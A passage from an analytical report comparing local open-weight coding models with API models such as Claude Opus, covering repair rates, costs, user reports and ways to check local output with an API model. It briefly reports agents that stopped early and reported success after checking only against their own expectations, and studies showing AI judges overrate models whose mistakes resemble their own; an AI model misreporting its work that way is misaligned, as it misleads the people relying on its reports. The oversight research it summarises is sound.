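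The keyword rule is crude, since "prefix" and "fixture" both contain "fix". But the project also required a type label on every commit, and by those labels the repair share rose from 41% to 69%, almost the same gap. A bigger problem is that documentation and housekeeping commits lower the repair share without making the code any better, and the Opus weeks had 63 of them while the GLM weeks had only 32. Dividing labelled repairs by new-feature commits avoids this. By that measure, repairs roughly doubled, from 2.7 per feature with Opus (101 repairs for 37 features) to 5.2 with GLM (255 for 49). Even this may understate the increase, because many of the Opus repairs concerned test infrastructure that the team was building in May.

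### Comparing changes of similar size

Repairs tend to be small changes. If June's work had simply involved more small changes, the repair share would have risen even with two equally reliable models. The numbers in this table are invented to show an extreme case:

| Invented commits | API model: repairs / others | Local model: repairs / others | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 16 / 4 | 64 / 16 | 1 |
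| Large changes | 16 / 64 | 4 / 16 | 1 |
| All changes | 32 / 68 | 68 / 32 | 4.5 |

The odds of a repair are the number of repairs divided by the number of other commits, and the odds ratio divides the local model's odds by the API model's. Over all the changes it is (68 ÷ 32) ÷ (32 ÷ 68) = 4.5, although the two models do equally well on small changes and equally well on large ones. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio removes this distortion by comparing the models within each group before combining the groups:

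stratified odds ratio = sum of (local repairs × API others ÷ group size) ÷ sum of (local others × API repairs ÷ group size)

In the invented example, each group adds 2.56 to both sums, so the result is 1 and the apparent difference disappears. In Pegatron's data it doesn't:

| Size of change | Repair share with Opus | Repair share with GLM | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 15.1% | 46.5% | 4.88 |
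| Medium | 61.2% | 80.6% | 2.63 |
| Small | 63.4% | 86.9% | 3.81 |
| Combined within groups | – | – | 3.61 |

The odds ratio is 3.61 with the grouping by size and 3.52 without it, so the mix of sizes explains none of the gap. The repair share was about 1.6 times as high. This is lower than the odds ratio because an odds ratio compares odds rather than shares.

Peng and colleagues call these groups difficulty tiers, but they assigned commits to them by the number of files, packages and lines changed, and a one-line repair can take a day to find. The grouping also can't correct for commit habits, since a developer who commits every attempted repair will record more of them than one who waits until the repair works. Peng and colleagues reply that the kinds of defect changed too, which habits alone wouldn't cause. But when they leave out repairs to tests and build systems, the difference in the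 mix of defects is not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### What else changed in June

The model, the compression, the serving software and the harness all changed on the same day. Anthropic develops Claude Code and Opus together, while Opencode gives open-weight models generic instructions. The harness can matter a great deal, as it did for the small Gemma model in Raschka's tests. Peng and colleagues had no uncompressed GLM to compare with, so they can't tell how many of the defects came from quantisation. They therefore describe their result as a comparison of two complete set-ups. In their data, the repair share showed no clear break when GLM-5.2 replaced GLM-5.1, even though GLM-5.2 scored far higher on benchmarks, which hints that the model isn't the whole explanation.

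The order of the two periods could also have mattered. By June the codebase had grown by 90,718 lines, and if Opus introduced a bug in May that the developer fixed in June, the repair counted against GLM. Still, the highest weekly ratio with Opus was 55.4% and the lowest with GLM was 63.8%. A jump at the switch fits the change of tools better than it fits a codebase slowly becoming harder to work on. Returning to Opus for another four weeks would have tested this more directly.

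The study's only subject knew the hypothesis and wrote the commit messages that were used as data. Applying the keyword rule automatically doesn't remove this source of bias if the wording of the messages shifted. The paper's very small p-values are not evidence about other developers, because all 613 commits come from one person and one project.

The paper also reports that 69.8% of commits in the GLM weeks fell in runs of three or more consecutive repairs, up from 35.0%. This adds little to the main result, since repairs scattered at random would have produced about 63% and 20%, respectively. A more informative measure is the median time between the day's first and last commits, which rose from 6.6 to 12.4 hours, though the agents often ran unattended and the developer wasn't necessarily working all that time.

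This GLM set-up probably required more repairs than the Opus one, perhaps twice as many for the same amount of new functionality. The evidence doesn't support applying the figure of 3.61 to another team.

### Prompt caching and the cost of a token

Because a harness resends the conversation with every request, requests to Opus averaged about 480,000 tokens, nearly all unchanged since the previous request. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse the key-value cache for that unchanged text. For the Opus models in the study, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in the cache and 0.1 times the normal price to read it back.

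| Opus tokens over 28 days | Millions | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not cached | 1 | $5.00 | $5 |
| Written to the cache | 108 | $6.25 | $675 |
| Read from the cache | 15,202 | $0.50 | $7,601 |
| Output | 20 | $25.00 | $504 |
| Total | 15,331 | $0.57 on average | $8,785 |

Without caching, the same tokens would have cost $77,059. GLM processed 906 million tokens, and the developer's share of the hardware cost $2,560. That is $2.83 per million tokens, about five times the API's average, mainly because one person used the machine so little. At the observed speed of 185 tokens a second, GLM could have generated all four weeks of its output in under eight hours, plus the time to process the prompts.

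The API bill was higher only because the Opus set-up processed 17 times as many tokens. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Claude Code's wordier way of working, and Raschka also found that it used more tokens than other harnesses. At Opus prices, GLM's tokens would have cost $1,281. A harness that used fewer tokens might therefore have saved more money than the new hardware did, if Opus had worked as well in it.

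### Total cost of ownership

Total cost of ownership includes computing, operations and staff time. The study priced its GPUs as if they were rented at $4 an hour each, a typical market rate in the summer of 2026, for either a 160-hour share of the month or all 672 hours. It also assumed that each repair took 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $35 an hour, the estimated rate for a senior engineer in Taiwan.

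| Cost over 28 days | Opus through the API | GLM, shared GPUs | GLM, reserved GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Electricity, operations staff, facilities | – | $893 | $893 |
| Repair time | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |
| Compared with the API | – | 40.1% lower | 43.8% higher |

The 160 hours are a billing convention, because the agents also ran at night. The saving with shared GPUs disappears if any one of these assumptions changes enough:

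| Assumption | Value in the study | The API becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Hours charged for the four GPUs | 160 | Above about 405 |
| Discount on the API's list price | None | Above about 45% |
| Cost of an engineer's hour | $35 | Above about $132 |
| Engineer's time per repair | 15 minutes | Above about 56 minutes |

The paper gives the limits for GPU hours and discounts, and the other two can be calculated from its figures. It calls the saving robust because it varied wages only between $27 and $45 an hour. An hourly cost of $132 is roughly $274,000 a year for a full-time engineer, which some American employers pay. The model excludes waiting time and slower progress on new features.

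API prices have since fallen past the limit in the table. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with cached reads at $0.20. At those prices, the tokens from the Opus weeks would cost $3,988, or $4,977 with repair time included. GLM on shared GPUs would now cost 18% more than Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40, with the same $0.20 for cached reads. Even Fable would come to about $5,900, about the same as GLM. These estimates assume that the newer Claude models would use as many tokens and need as many repairs as the old ones.

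Hardware costs are changing too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of computing power in November. Shared hardware would match Opus 5.5 on cost if rent fell from $4 to about $2.60 per GPU-hour. Better open-weight models would also help. GLM-5.3 would run on the same GPUs, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* cites an Intelligence Index score of 60 for it in August. Peng and colleagues report a score of 51 for GLM-5.2 in July. If GLM-5.3 needed no more repairs than Opus did, the shared GPUs would again be cheaper, by 11%.

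A company can also rent an open-weight model by the token and avoid paying for idle GPUs. The hosting company Doubleword offers *GLM-5.3* at $1.40 for input, $0.28 for cached reads and $4.40 for output. This table prices the tokens from each half of the study at three sets of rates:

| Price list | Tokens from the Opus weeks | Tokens from the GLM weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | $8,785 | $1,281 |
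| Opus 5.5 | $3,988 | $869 |
| GLM-5.3 from Doubleword | $4,498 | $412 |

At the rates in Puter's *Z.ai GLM API Pricing* (2026), renting GLM-5.2 by the token would have cost about $400 for the GLM weeks, compared with $3,453 for the shared GPUs and their running costs. Someone who only wants to save money should therefore rent the model before considering hardware. Renting doesn't help a company that self-hosts to keep its code in-house, though. GLM-5.2 also costs more than Opus 5.5 on the heavily cached tokens of the Opus weeks, because Opus 5.5's cached reads are cheaper. Doubleword sells a 320-billion-parameter model, which it describes as better at coding than GLM-5.2, for roughly a tenth of GLM-5.3's price.

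### Buying the GPUs

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) defines the break-even point as the moment when the accumulated cost of local hardware equals the accumulated cost of the API. With Pegatron's repair time added, this becomes

28-day periods to break even = purchase price ÷ (API bill − running costs − extra repair time)

Thunder Compute's *nvidia b200 pricing* estimates $450,000 to $550,000 for a system with eight B200s, so four would cost about $250,000. With one developer at July's API prices, the company would recover that cost in 250,000 ÷ (8,785 − 893 − 1,418), or 39 periods, which is three years. At Opus 5.5's prices, it would take more than eleven years, and the hardware would be obsolete by then. Ten equally heavy users sharing the four GPUs could recover the cost in under ten months, provided the company already employs people to run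 the hardware. Yoneda's test, with 90 users on eight GPUs, suggests that four could serve ten users.

### Sending only some commits to the API

If GLM is worst on large changes, a company could send those to Opus and keep the rest in-house. Peng and colleagues simulated this with all 613 commits from both periods. They assigned each size of change to one model, applied that model's observed repair rate for that size, and added a flat computing cost per commit. The last column shows their calculation repeated with Opus 5.5's prices.

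| Changes sent to Opus | Repair share | Total cost, July prices | Total cost, Opus 5.5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | $11,419 | $6,622 |
| Large and medium | 57.9% | $9,890 | $6,892 |
| Large only | 64.6% | $8,412 | $7,066 |
| None | 73.4% | $7,388 | $7,388 |

At July's prices, shifting more work from the API to GLM always saved money but added repairs. At the newer prices, sending everything to the API costs the least and requires the fewest repairs.

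The simulation could hardly have found a mixture that won on both counts, because GLM had a higher repair rate for every size of change. It is also an odd model of routing. Repair commits fix faulty earlier code, so giving the original task to a better model should make some of them unnecessary, but the simulation keeps all 613 commits and changes only the chance that each one is a repair. It also sorts commits by their final size, which a real router would have to estimate before the work is done, and it leaves out escalation, in which a task starts on the local model and moves to the API only after repeated failures.

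### A small company that kept the API for coding

Grayhat, a software company with fewer than 40 employees, had a worse experience with local coding models but found another use for them. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried Kimi and DeepSeek models as replacements for Claude Code and Codex. On realistic consumer hardware, the models handled small requests but were either too slow to work across a whole codebase or too likely to break unrelated parts of it.

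Grayhat kept its commercial agents for complex coding and put a small Gemma model on a PC with a 16 GB graphics card. The local model finds and summarises internal documents and turns finished work into tickets for the project tracker. From watching people work, the company estimates that such coordination had made up 30 to 40% of its commercial AI use and that the local model can do about 90% of it, which would replace 27 to 36% of the total. However, the two parts of the coordination share that Bazaz and colleagues list add up to only 30 to 35%.

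The financial gain is small. Grayhat paid $325 a month, almost all of it for seven Claude and seven Codex subscriptions, and the work it moved was worth $88 to $117 of that. The local system costs $10 to $30 a month to run, not counting the PC or the engineers' time. At Pegatron's wage rate, two or three hours of maintenance a month would cancel the saving. Because the subscriptions are flat-rate, the company saves nothing until it cancels some of them.

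Employees hardly used the system at first. In 11 interviews, they made eight comments about how hard it was to set up and five about the quality of the AI. Use improved after Grayhat moved the configuration to a central server. The most common comments were then complaints about reliability and requests for new features.

### The same work on a laptop

The GLM model in the Pegatron study took up 465 GB, so a laptop would have to run a much smaller model. Some newer small models have published coding scores close to GLM-5.2's, but GLM-5.2 scored only a few points below Opus and still needed far more repairs.

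Memory would be a bigger obstacle than speed. At the speeds Bartlett measured on a home graphics card, reading the uncached part of GLM's prompts would take about 22 hours and writing its output about 32 hours, spread over four weeks. But GLM's requests averaged 73,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that fit beside a 27-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card, so the harness would have to keep summarising the conversation.

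The programming language may affect how much repair work is left. The repair share rose from 41.7% with Opus to 63.3% with GLM in TypeScript, where a compiler checks types before the program runs, and from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python. The TypeScript compiler probably let the agent catch some mistakes before the developer committed them.

Whether a laptop saves money depends largely on whether its owner would otherwise pay for an API or a subscription. A $3,988 API bill would pay for 114 extra hours of repairs at $35 an hour, nearly three times the 40.5 extra hours that Pegatron counted. But at Grayhat's prices, one Claude and one Codex subscription together cost about $45 a month, which would pay for only five extra repairs. Heavy users can reach a subscription's limits, as Grayhat did when it used up five Claude seats halfway through a billing period. For users who stay within those limits,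 a local coding model has to be almost as reliable as the frontier model to save money.

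## What users of local models report

Pegatron and Grayhat kept records of their work, but most people who run models at home have only their impressions. Hundreds of these impressions appear in a June 2026 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about whether anyone had replaced Claude or GPT with a local model for daily coding. The commenters describe much the same faults in small local models but disagree about whether the models are good enough.

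### Checking a count of 57 Qwen users

TechStackups' *Has Anyone Replaced Claude or GPT With a Local Model for Coding?* sorts 416 of the comments. Claude drafted the article and a human contributor edited it. Among commenters who reported running or evaluating a model themselves for local coding, the article lists 57 under Qwen, 18 under Gemma and six under DeepSeek.

The article also says that most people who tried a local model don't consider it a full replacement for frontier models in serious daily work, though dozens use one every day and are happy with it. But the article counted models, tools and hardware, not people's opinions of local models, so "most" isn't based on a count.

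The article prints the names, so anyone can compare them with the thread. The 57 include at least four people who rejected local models, one of whom has to use Qwen3.6-27B at work and calls it "next to useless". A fifth critic tested models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. A sixth person answered the thread's question with "Local? No." and runs Qwen on data-centre GPUs for documents. The list leaves out at least one enthusiast, who wrote that Qwen 3.5 had ended their need for any cloud API but appears under hardware and not under Qwen. The number 57 is a fair estimate of how many commenters had tried Qwen, but not of how many recommend it.

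The comments support the article's conclusion better than its counts do. At least a dozen of the 57 still use a frontier model for part of their work. Several run Qwen for personal projects and use Claude or GPT at their jobs, where the employer pays. Others split the work by difficulty. One does about 90% of their coding with Qwen3.6-27B and uses Codex for complicated problems and polishing user interfaces. Another sends Claude about 10% of their requests, which is few enough to stay within the limits of the cheapest plan.

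Three of the satisfied users had never seriously used a frontier coding tool, so they can say that a local model is good enough for their own work but have no basis for judging whether it matches a frontier model.

### Faults that many users describe

Reports of specific faults are better evidence than overall verdicts, because people with different computers describe the same faults. Greenpants, a commenter who runs Qwen3.6 35B-A3B entirely offline, says it takes the easiest route whenever the instructions leave something open and often gets stuck in loops. Greenpants also says it gets the command for editing a file wrong surprisingly often, then rereads files instead of simply trying again. Another user saw both Qwen and Gemma need five or six attempts to edit a five-line function. Raschka found similar mistakes in testing, and the Qwen team itself warns about repetition.

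Several satisfied users have adapted to these faults by breaking jobs into small steps, naming the files to change and starting a new conversation for each step. This takes effort and requires knowing the codebase well. Greenpants told a commenter who doesn't write code that switching to an offline model probably wasn't feasible for them.

Readers can seldom check success stories, but one commenter tried a networking tool that a developer had linked to as an example of their work with Gemma 4 31B, which they use for all their agent coding. The developer had described a careful, test-driven method and was pleased with the results. The tool worked well enough to seem useful, but the commenter found four problems within about a day. For example, its built-in health check reported no problems on a system where a security restriction should have made the check fail, and domain names stopped working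 if the settings listed more than one DNS server. A frontier model might have made the same mistakes.

### Reasons that don't depend on quality

Many people run local models for reasons that have little to do with how good the models are. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied these reasons on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify open models. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. After software grouped the posts by topic, they chose 23 relevant topics and sampled from the most discussed posts in each. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher then labelled the themes and discussed them with the rest of the team.

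This method can identify the reasons people give, but not how common each one is. The posts are also older than every small model released in 2026, so what they say about quality is out of date. The motives have aged better, and most of them reappear in the Hacker News thread:

- **Control.** One forum member's workflows broke when a provider changed its API model without notice.
- **Privacy.** Another member used language models in therapy and had to protect patients' information. Greenpants works for a European organisation that has no clear rules on AI, and keeps its source code on machines that can't send it anywhere.
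- **No meter.** Forum members experiment more freely when each attempt costs only electricity. A Hacker News user likes never having to think about prices, quotas or the time of day.
- **No refusals.** Forum members object to the safety filters of closed models. They use "uncensored" versions of open ones for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play.
- **Offline use and principle.** One Hacker News user doesn't want to be stuck whenever the internet connection fails. Another has ethical objections to OpenAI and Anthropic and would otherwise hardly use language models at all.

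A local model can meet most of these needs even if it codes badly, and this changes what its users mean by "good". If the law or an employer forbids users from sending code to an outside company, they must choose between a local model such as Qwen and no model. They can reasonably be delighted with a model that someone free to use Opus would reject.

Usage limits have a similar effect. In *Local LLMs Can Work Better Than Claude, At Least For Some*, August (2026) describes a programmer who kept reaching the limits of a $20 Claude plan and couldn't justify a more expensive one. He switched to Qwen2.5 Coder 14B, already an old model, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. It handles large projects less well than Claude, but he designs the program himself and mainly wants help finding his mistakes.

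Users' reports about speed and cost conflict. Tunguz considers latency, the delay before an answer, the only reason for running models locally that really matters. In a separate Hacker News comment, a user who had spent about $25,000 on three machines reports that local models were slower. ChatGPT had answered about 1,000 mathematics questions in one night for $25, while two of the machines running Gemma 4 31B answered about 40 in seven hours. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take more than a week. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Tunguz tested a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, while Gemma 4 31B is dense and therefore much slower.

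Two members of r/LocalLLaMA disagree about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. The other estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to recover its price. The first calculation excludes the price of hardware, which is most of the cost in the second. Forum members also complained about difficult installation and open models' weaker command of languages other than English.

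### A business owner and 80 physicists

A local model can earn back its cost without replacing a frontier model. Ellis (2026) reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that a workstation graphics card paid for itself within two or three months at his small software company and still serves a specific business purpose there. But he uses Claude or Codex for most of his own work. He doesn't trust Qwen unsupervised because it can loop endlessly or make things up, especially when it is compressed to fit a consumer card.

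Ellis also explains why he discounts Qwen's benchmark scores. Qwen3.6-27B is only 11 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark uses only Python, and most Python code does one thing at a time. His company uses the language Go to write distributed systems, in which many processes run at once and exchange data. A fix in such a system can depend on code in several distant places.

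His company sells software that customers run on their own infrastructure, so it would have benefited from an enthusiastic verdict on local models, which makes his caution more believable. The payback period is harder to apply elsewhere because it depends on having a job that keeps the card busy and is worth paying for.

In October 2026, more than 80 particle theorists gave a harsher judgement about more difficult work in a white paper for the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) write in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* that open models are "not an equivalent substitute for frontier models" and are less useful in practice for general theoretical physics. They would like open models to be good enough, because these are cheaper and can keep data in-house. But they warn that theorists would be at a disadvantage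 if their institutions made them rely on open models alone.

The white paper reports no test to support this judgement, and one of its aims is to secure funding for access to frontier models. It is also mostly about unsolved research problems. For predictable tasks, Fleming and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to find where frontier access may be unnecessary. Their judgement therefore doesn't conflict with that of a programmer who is happy to use Qwen for renaming functions.

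### Why local use is hard to count

Usage records would be better evidence of adoption than comments, but a model that runs offline doesn't send any. Hosting companies can count the tokens they process for open-weight models, but that traffic isn't local use. One commenter in the June thread runs at least 80% of their coding sessions on open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, all on other companies' hardware. Hosting statistics would include those sessions but nothing that Greenpants does.

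Download counts don't show how much a model is used, because one download can serve a whole company and another may never run. Some harnesses send usage data to their makers, but people who chose a local model for privacy are the most likely to turn this off. TechStackups' figures don't measure the amount of use either, because they count someone who ran Qwen for an afternoon the same as someone who uses it all day.

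We can't estimate a success rate from the comments, since nobody knows how many people tried a local model, gave up and never wrote about it. A thread about replacing Claude attracts people who have done so and people who tried and were annoyed, while developers who never considered it have little reason to reply. A few commenters were also promoting their own products, and one said they could no longer tell honest criticism from posts written for the AI companies.

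### One model, opposite verdicts

One commenter finds Qwen3.6-27B next to useless, while another now uses nothing else for coding. The satisfied user runs a 6-bit copy on an RTX 5090. The dissatisfied one doesn't mention compression, context or harness, so readers can't tell whether the difference comes from the set-up, the work or the person's standards. Another commenter complains that people in such threads typically praise a model and leave out everything needed to repeat the result.

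Two users found that compressing the key-value cache too far led to faulty tool calls. Others traced long delays to software that reprocessed the whole conversation on every turn. Qwen3.6 can reduce this reprocessing by keeping its earlier reasoning in the conversation, but the option is off by default, and users who don't know about it may conclude that the model is slow.

In a discussion of Ellis's article, a Hacker News commenter warns that luck may explain an unusually good or bad result, or why one way of prompting seems better than another. Two or three successful jobs are even weaker evidence than Raschka's five-question test.

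People also find it hard to judge how much time a model saves them. Greenpants estimates that Opus makes them 15 times as fast and local Qwen five times as fast, and is amazed to get the second for free. By those estimates, a job that takes 15 hours by hand would take one hour with Opus and three with Qwen. The two extra hours would cost $70 at the $35 an hour in the Pegatron study. But developers rarely do the same job twice, so they compare the time a job took with a guess at how long it would otherwise have taken.

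Another commenter, who prefers Claude, says that work feels faster when it is going well but doubts that it is more productive. They suspect that the models add unnecessary complexity that somebody will have to maintain later. If so, users of API models may be overestimating their gains too, and such impressions can't show which group is more mistaken.

One user in the June thread has a better method, which is to test each model on real tasks from codebases they have written over the years, such as finding bugs and adding features, and record the result and the total time. On their machine, a compressed copy of Step 3.7 Flash, another open-weight model, beat Qwen3.6-27B on all of these tasks. They add that Qwen handles vague requests better, but they don't make such requests. Their ranking shows which model suits their own work, though it may not hold for anyone else's.

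## Checking a local model's output against an API model

Many people who do most of their work with a local model can also use an API model to check the results. There are four common ways to do this. In a review, the API model reads the local output and returns a verdict. In a comparison, it does the same task separately, and software or a person looks for differences between the two answers. In escalation, it takes over only if a test fails or the local model's confidence is low. In planning, it breaks the job into small steps for the local model to carry out. An API model can't correct a mistake it would make itself. All four methods also send at least part of the task to the provider.

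### Reviewing the output

The software sends the API model the original request, the files or documents the task depends on, and the local model's output. The API model returns a verdict, preferably with reasons a person can check. When Raschka has a frontier model audit the code of an unfamiliar harness, he asks for the file and line of each serious problem.

Suppose a local model gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right. The reviewer flags 70% of the 200 wrong outputs and 10% of the 800 right ones. The API model then redoes 140 + 80 = 220 tasks, while 720 right outputs and 60 wrong ones go through unchanged. If the API model gets 90% of any group of tasks right, it gets 198 of the 220 right. Together the two models get 918 tasks right, compared with 900 if the API model did them all.

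But tasks that one model fails tend to be hard for others too. Suppose instead that the API model is right on 60% of the tasks that the local model failed and on 98% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is almost the same (120 + 784 = 904 tasks), but of the tasks sent to it, it now corrects only 84 of the 140 that the local model got wrong and gets 78 of the other 80 right. With the 720 correct outputs kept from the local model, the total is 882, fewer than the 904 from using the API model for everything.

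The figure of 882 assumes that the reviewer flags errors it can't fix as often as errors it can. If it flagged all 120 errors it can fix and only 20 of the other 80, the total would be 918 again. Missing an error that the API model couldn't have corrected doesn't change the number of right answers, but it leaves the user without a warning.

The reviewer's reading also costs money. Suppose each task has 3,000 tokens of instructions and material and needs a 500-token answer. At Opus 5.5's prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, doing one task costs 2.2 cents. Reviewing it costs 1.5 cents, because the model has to read both the task and the answer before it writes a 50-token verdict. Reviewing all 1,000 tasks and redoing 220 comes to $15 + $4.84 = $19.84, compared with $22 for sending everything to the API model in the first place. If the reviewer writes 300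 tokens per verdict, the total rises to $24.84. Reviewing saves money only when

cost of one review < (1 − share of tasks redone) × cost of doing one task

Long answers make this easier to achieve because input tokens cost less than output tokens. With 500 tokens of input and a 3,000-token answer, the API model alone would cost $62, while the reviews and repairs would cost $28.64.

The detection rates of 70% and 10% are invented. A development team can measure the real rates by giving the reviewer old changes it already knows are good or bad. With 50 known bugs, a measured detection rate of 70% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

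Frontier models can be poor judges of their own code. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine of them on 69 programming jobs, each with 5 to 15 steps that built on the model's earlier code. The models often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole job. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. A separate reviewer should therefore get the request and the changed files, because an agent's own report may leave out the problem. A reviewer who only reads the code may still miss faults that appear when the program runs, like the proxy fault at Pegatron.

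### Mistakes that both models make

How often two models fail on the same task depends on their error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation *ρ* between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation:

share of tasks both get wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model fails on 10% of tasks and another on 5%, both fail on 0.5% of tasks when their errors are independent, and on as many as 5% when the better model fails only where the other does. The rate of shared mistakes can therefore vary tenfold even when each model's accuracy is known.

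In the less favourable version of the worked example, the local model fails on 20% of tasks, the API model on 9.6% and both on 8%, which implies a correlation of about 0.52 between their failures. Measured correlations are often lower. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 0.27 among 18 models on hard programming-contest problems and 0.53 among 67 models on open-ended mathematics. At 0.27, the API model would be right on about 75% of the tasks that the local model failed, and review would bring the number of correct tasks to about 900, roughly what the API model achieves alone. These correlations are averages over many pairs, so the failures of a particular local model and API model could be more or less correlated.

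When two models make different mistakes on the same question, their answers at least disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, between models of similar size, and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies.

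Choosing an API model from a different family than the local model doesn't do much to reduce the mistakes they share. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as their text. With one way of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly. The correlation accounts for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the models' error rates account for the rest. A checker's accuracy on the kind of work in question therefore probably matters more than who made it.

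Shared mistakes also make reviews too lenient. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An API model is usually more accurate than the local model it reviews, so it will tend to overrate the local model.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models as judges of free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The bias also extends to other developers' models. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled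 their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who has a large Qwen model review a small one may therefore get inflated scores, and using another company's model as the judge removes only part of the problem.

The judges and models in both studies are now old, but newer models may not have solved the problem. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, and Chen's measurements from June 2026 still show substantial correlations.

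Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

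The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the errors are matters of opinion, but a user who paid for all nine judges would still get little more than one good judge provides.

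### Comparing separate answers

In a comparison, the software sends the API model the task and its materials but not the local output, so a plausible wrong answer from the local model can't mislead the API model. The user gets a list of doubtful results, but pays the full API price for every task because the API model returns a complete second answer each time.

In the less favourable version of the worked example, both models are right on 784 tasks, exactly one is right on 136, and both are wrong on 80. If the two wrong answers match on 60% of those 80 tasks, as in Kim and colleagues' four-option questions, the models agree on 784 right answers and 48 wrong ones. A person who looks only at the disagreements examines 168 tasks and finds 152 of the local model's 200 errors. The 48 errors this person misses are about 6% of the answers on which the models agree.

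If the person picks the right answer whenever one of the models has it, the total is 920. No way of choosing between the two answers can do better, because neither model is right on the remaining 80. Chen shows that the same limit applies to any number of models. On the programming-contest problems, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63, so even a perfect choice among their answers would have been right only 92% of the time. The limit also depends on the form of the question. When 79 science questions had answer options, at least one model got each of them right. When the same questions had no options, as is the case for most office work and programming, there were ten that no model got right.

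Answers that are numbers or labels are easy to compare. Summaries and programs are harder, because two correct ones can be written very differently. A developer can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. For prose, someone has to judge whether the differences matter, and if another model does the judging, its verdicts may be biased.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that can reveal some shared mistakes without an answer key. The user asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. An office could check a contract this way by asking whether it renews automatically and then whether it ends unless someone renews it. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject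 the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in text answers, depending on the test.

### Escalating after a failure

Escalation costs less than reviewing or comparing every local answer because the API model handles only some of the tasks. The software sends it a task, sometimes with the failed attempt and the error message, and receives a finished answer. The savings depend on how accurately the software detects wrong local answers.

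Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, built an early version of this approach from commercial APIs. They trained a small model to score each answer's reliability from 0 to 1. In one test, the system had to tell from financial headlines which way the price of gold had moved. It sent each headline first to GPT-J, a cheap model, and accepted the answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it sent the headline to a second model, J1-Large, and accepted a score above 0.37. Only the remaining headlines went to GPT-4. This cost a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5 points more accurate. The better-known saving of up to 98% is for a different setting of the same system, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains. Such savings were possible partly because GPT-4 charged 150 times as much as GPT-J for input. The scoring model needed past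 examples with known answers, which many users don't have.

In *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a small model checks its own answer against the source text. In one example, the passage stated that the emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC. Llama 2 answered 1990, then rejected that answer when asked to check it against the passage. The software runs this check several times and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as a measure of confidence. Because these self-checks are unreliable, a separate program learns from as few as 50 examples how far to trust them and when a larger model would be worth the money. AutoMix cut costs by more than half for similar performance, but all its tasks supplied a text to check the answer against, which a model checking an answer from memory would not have.

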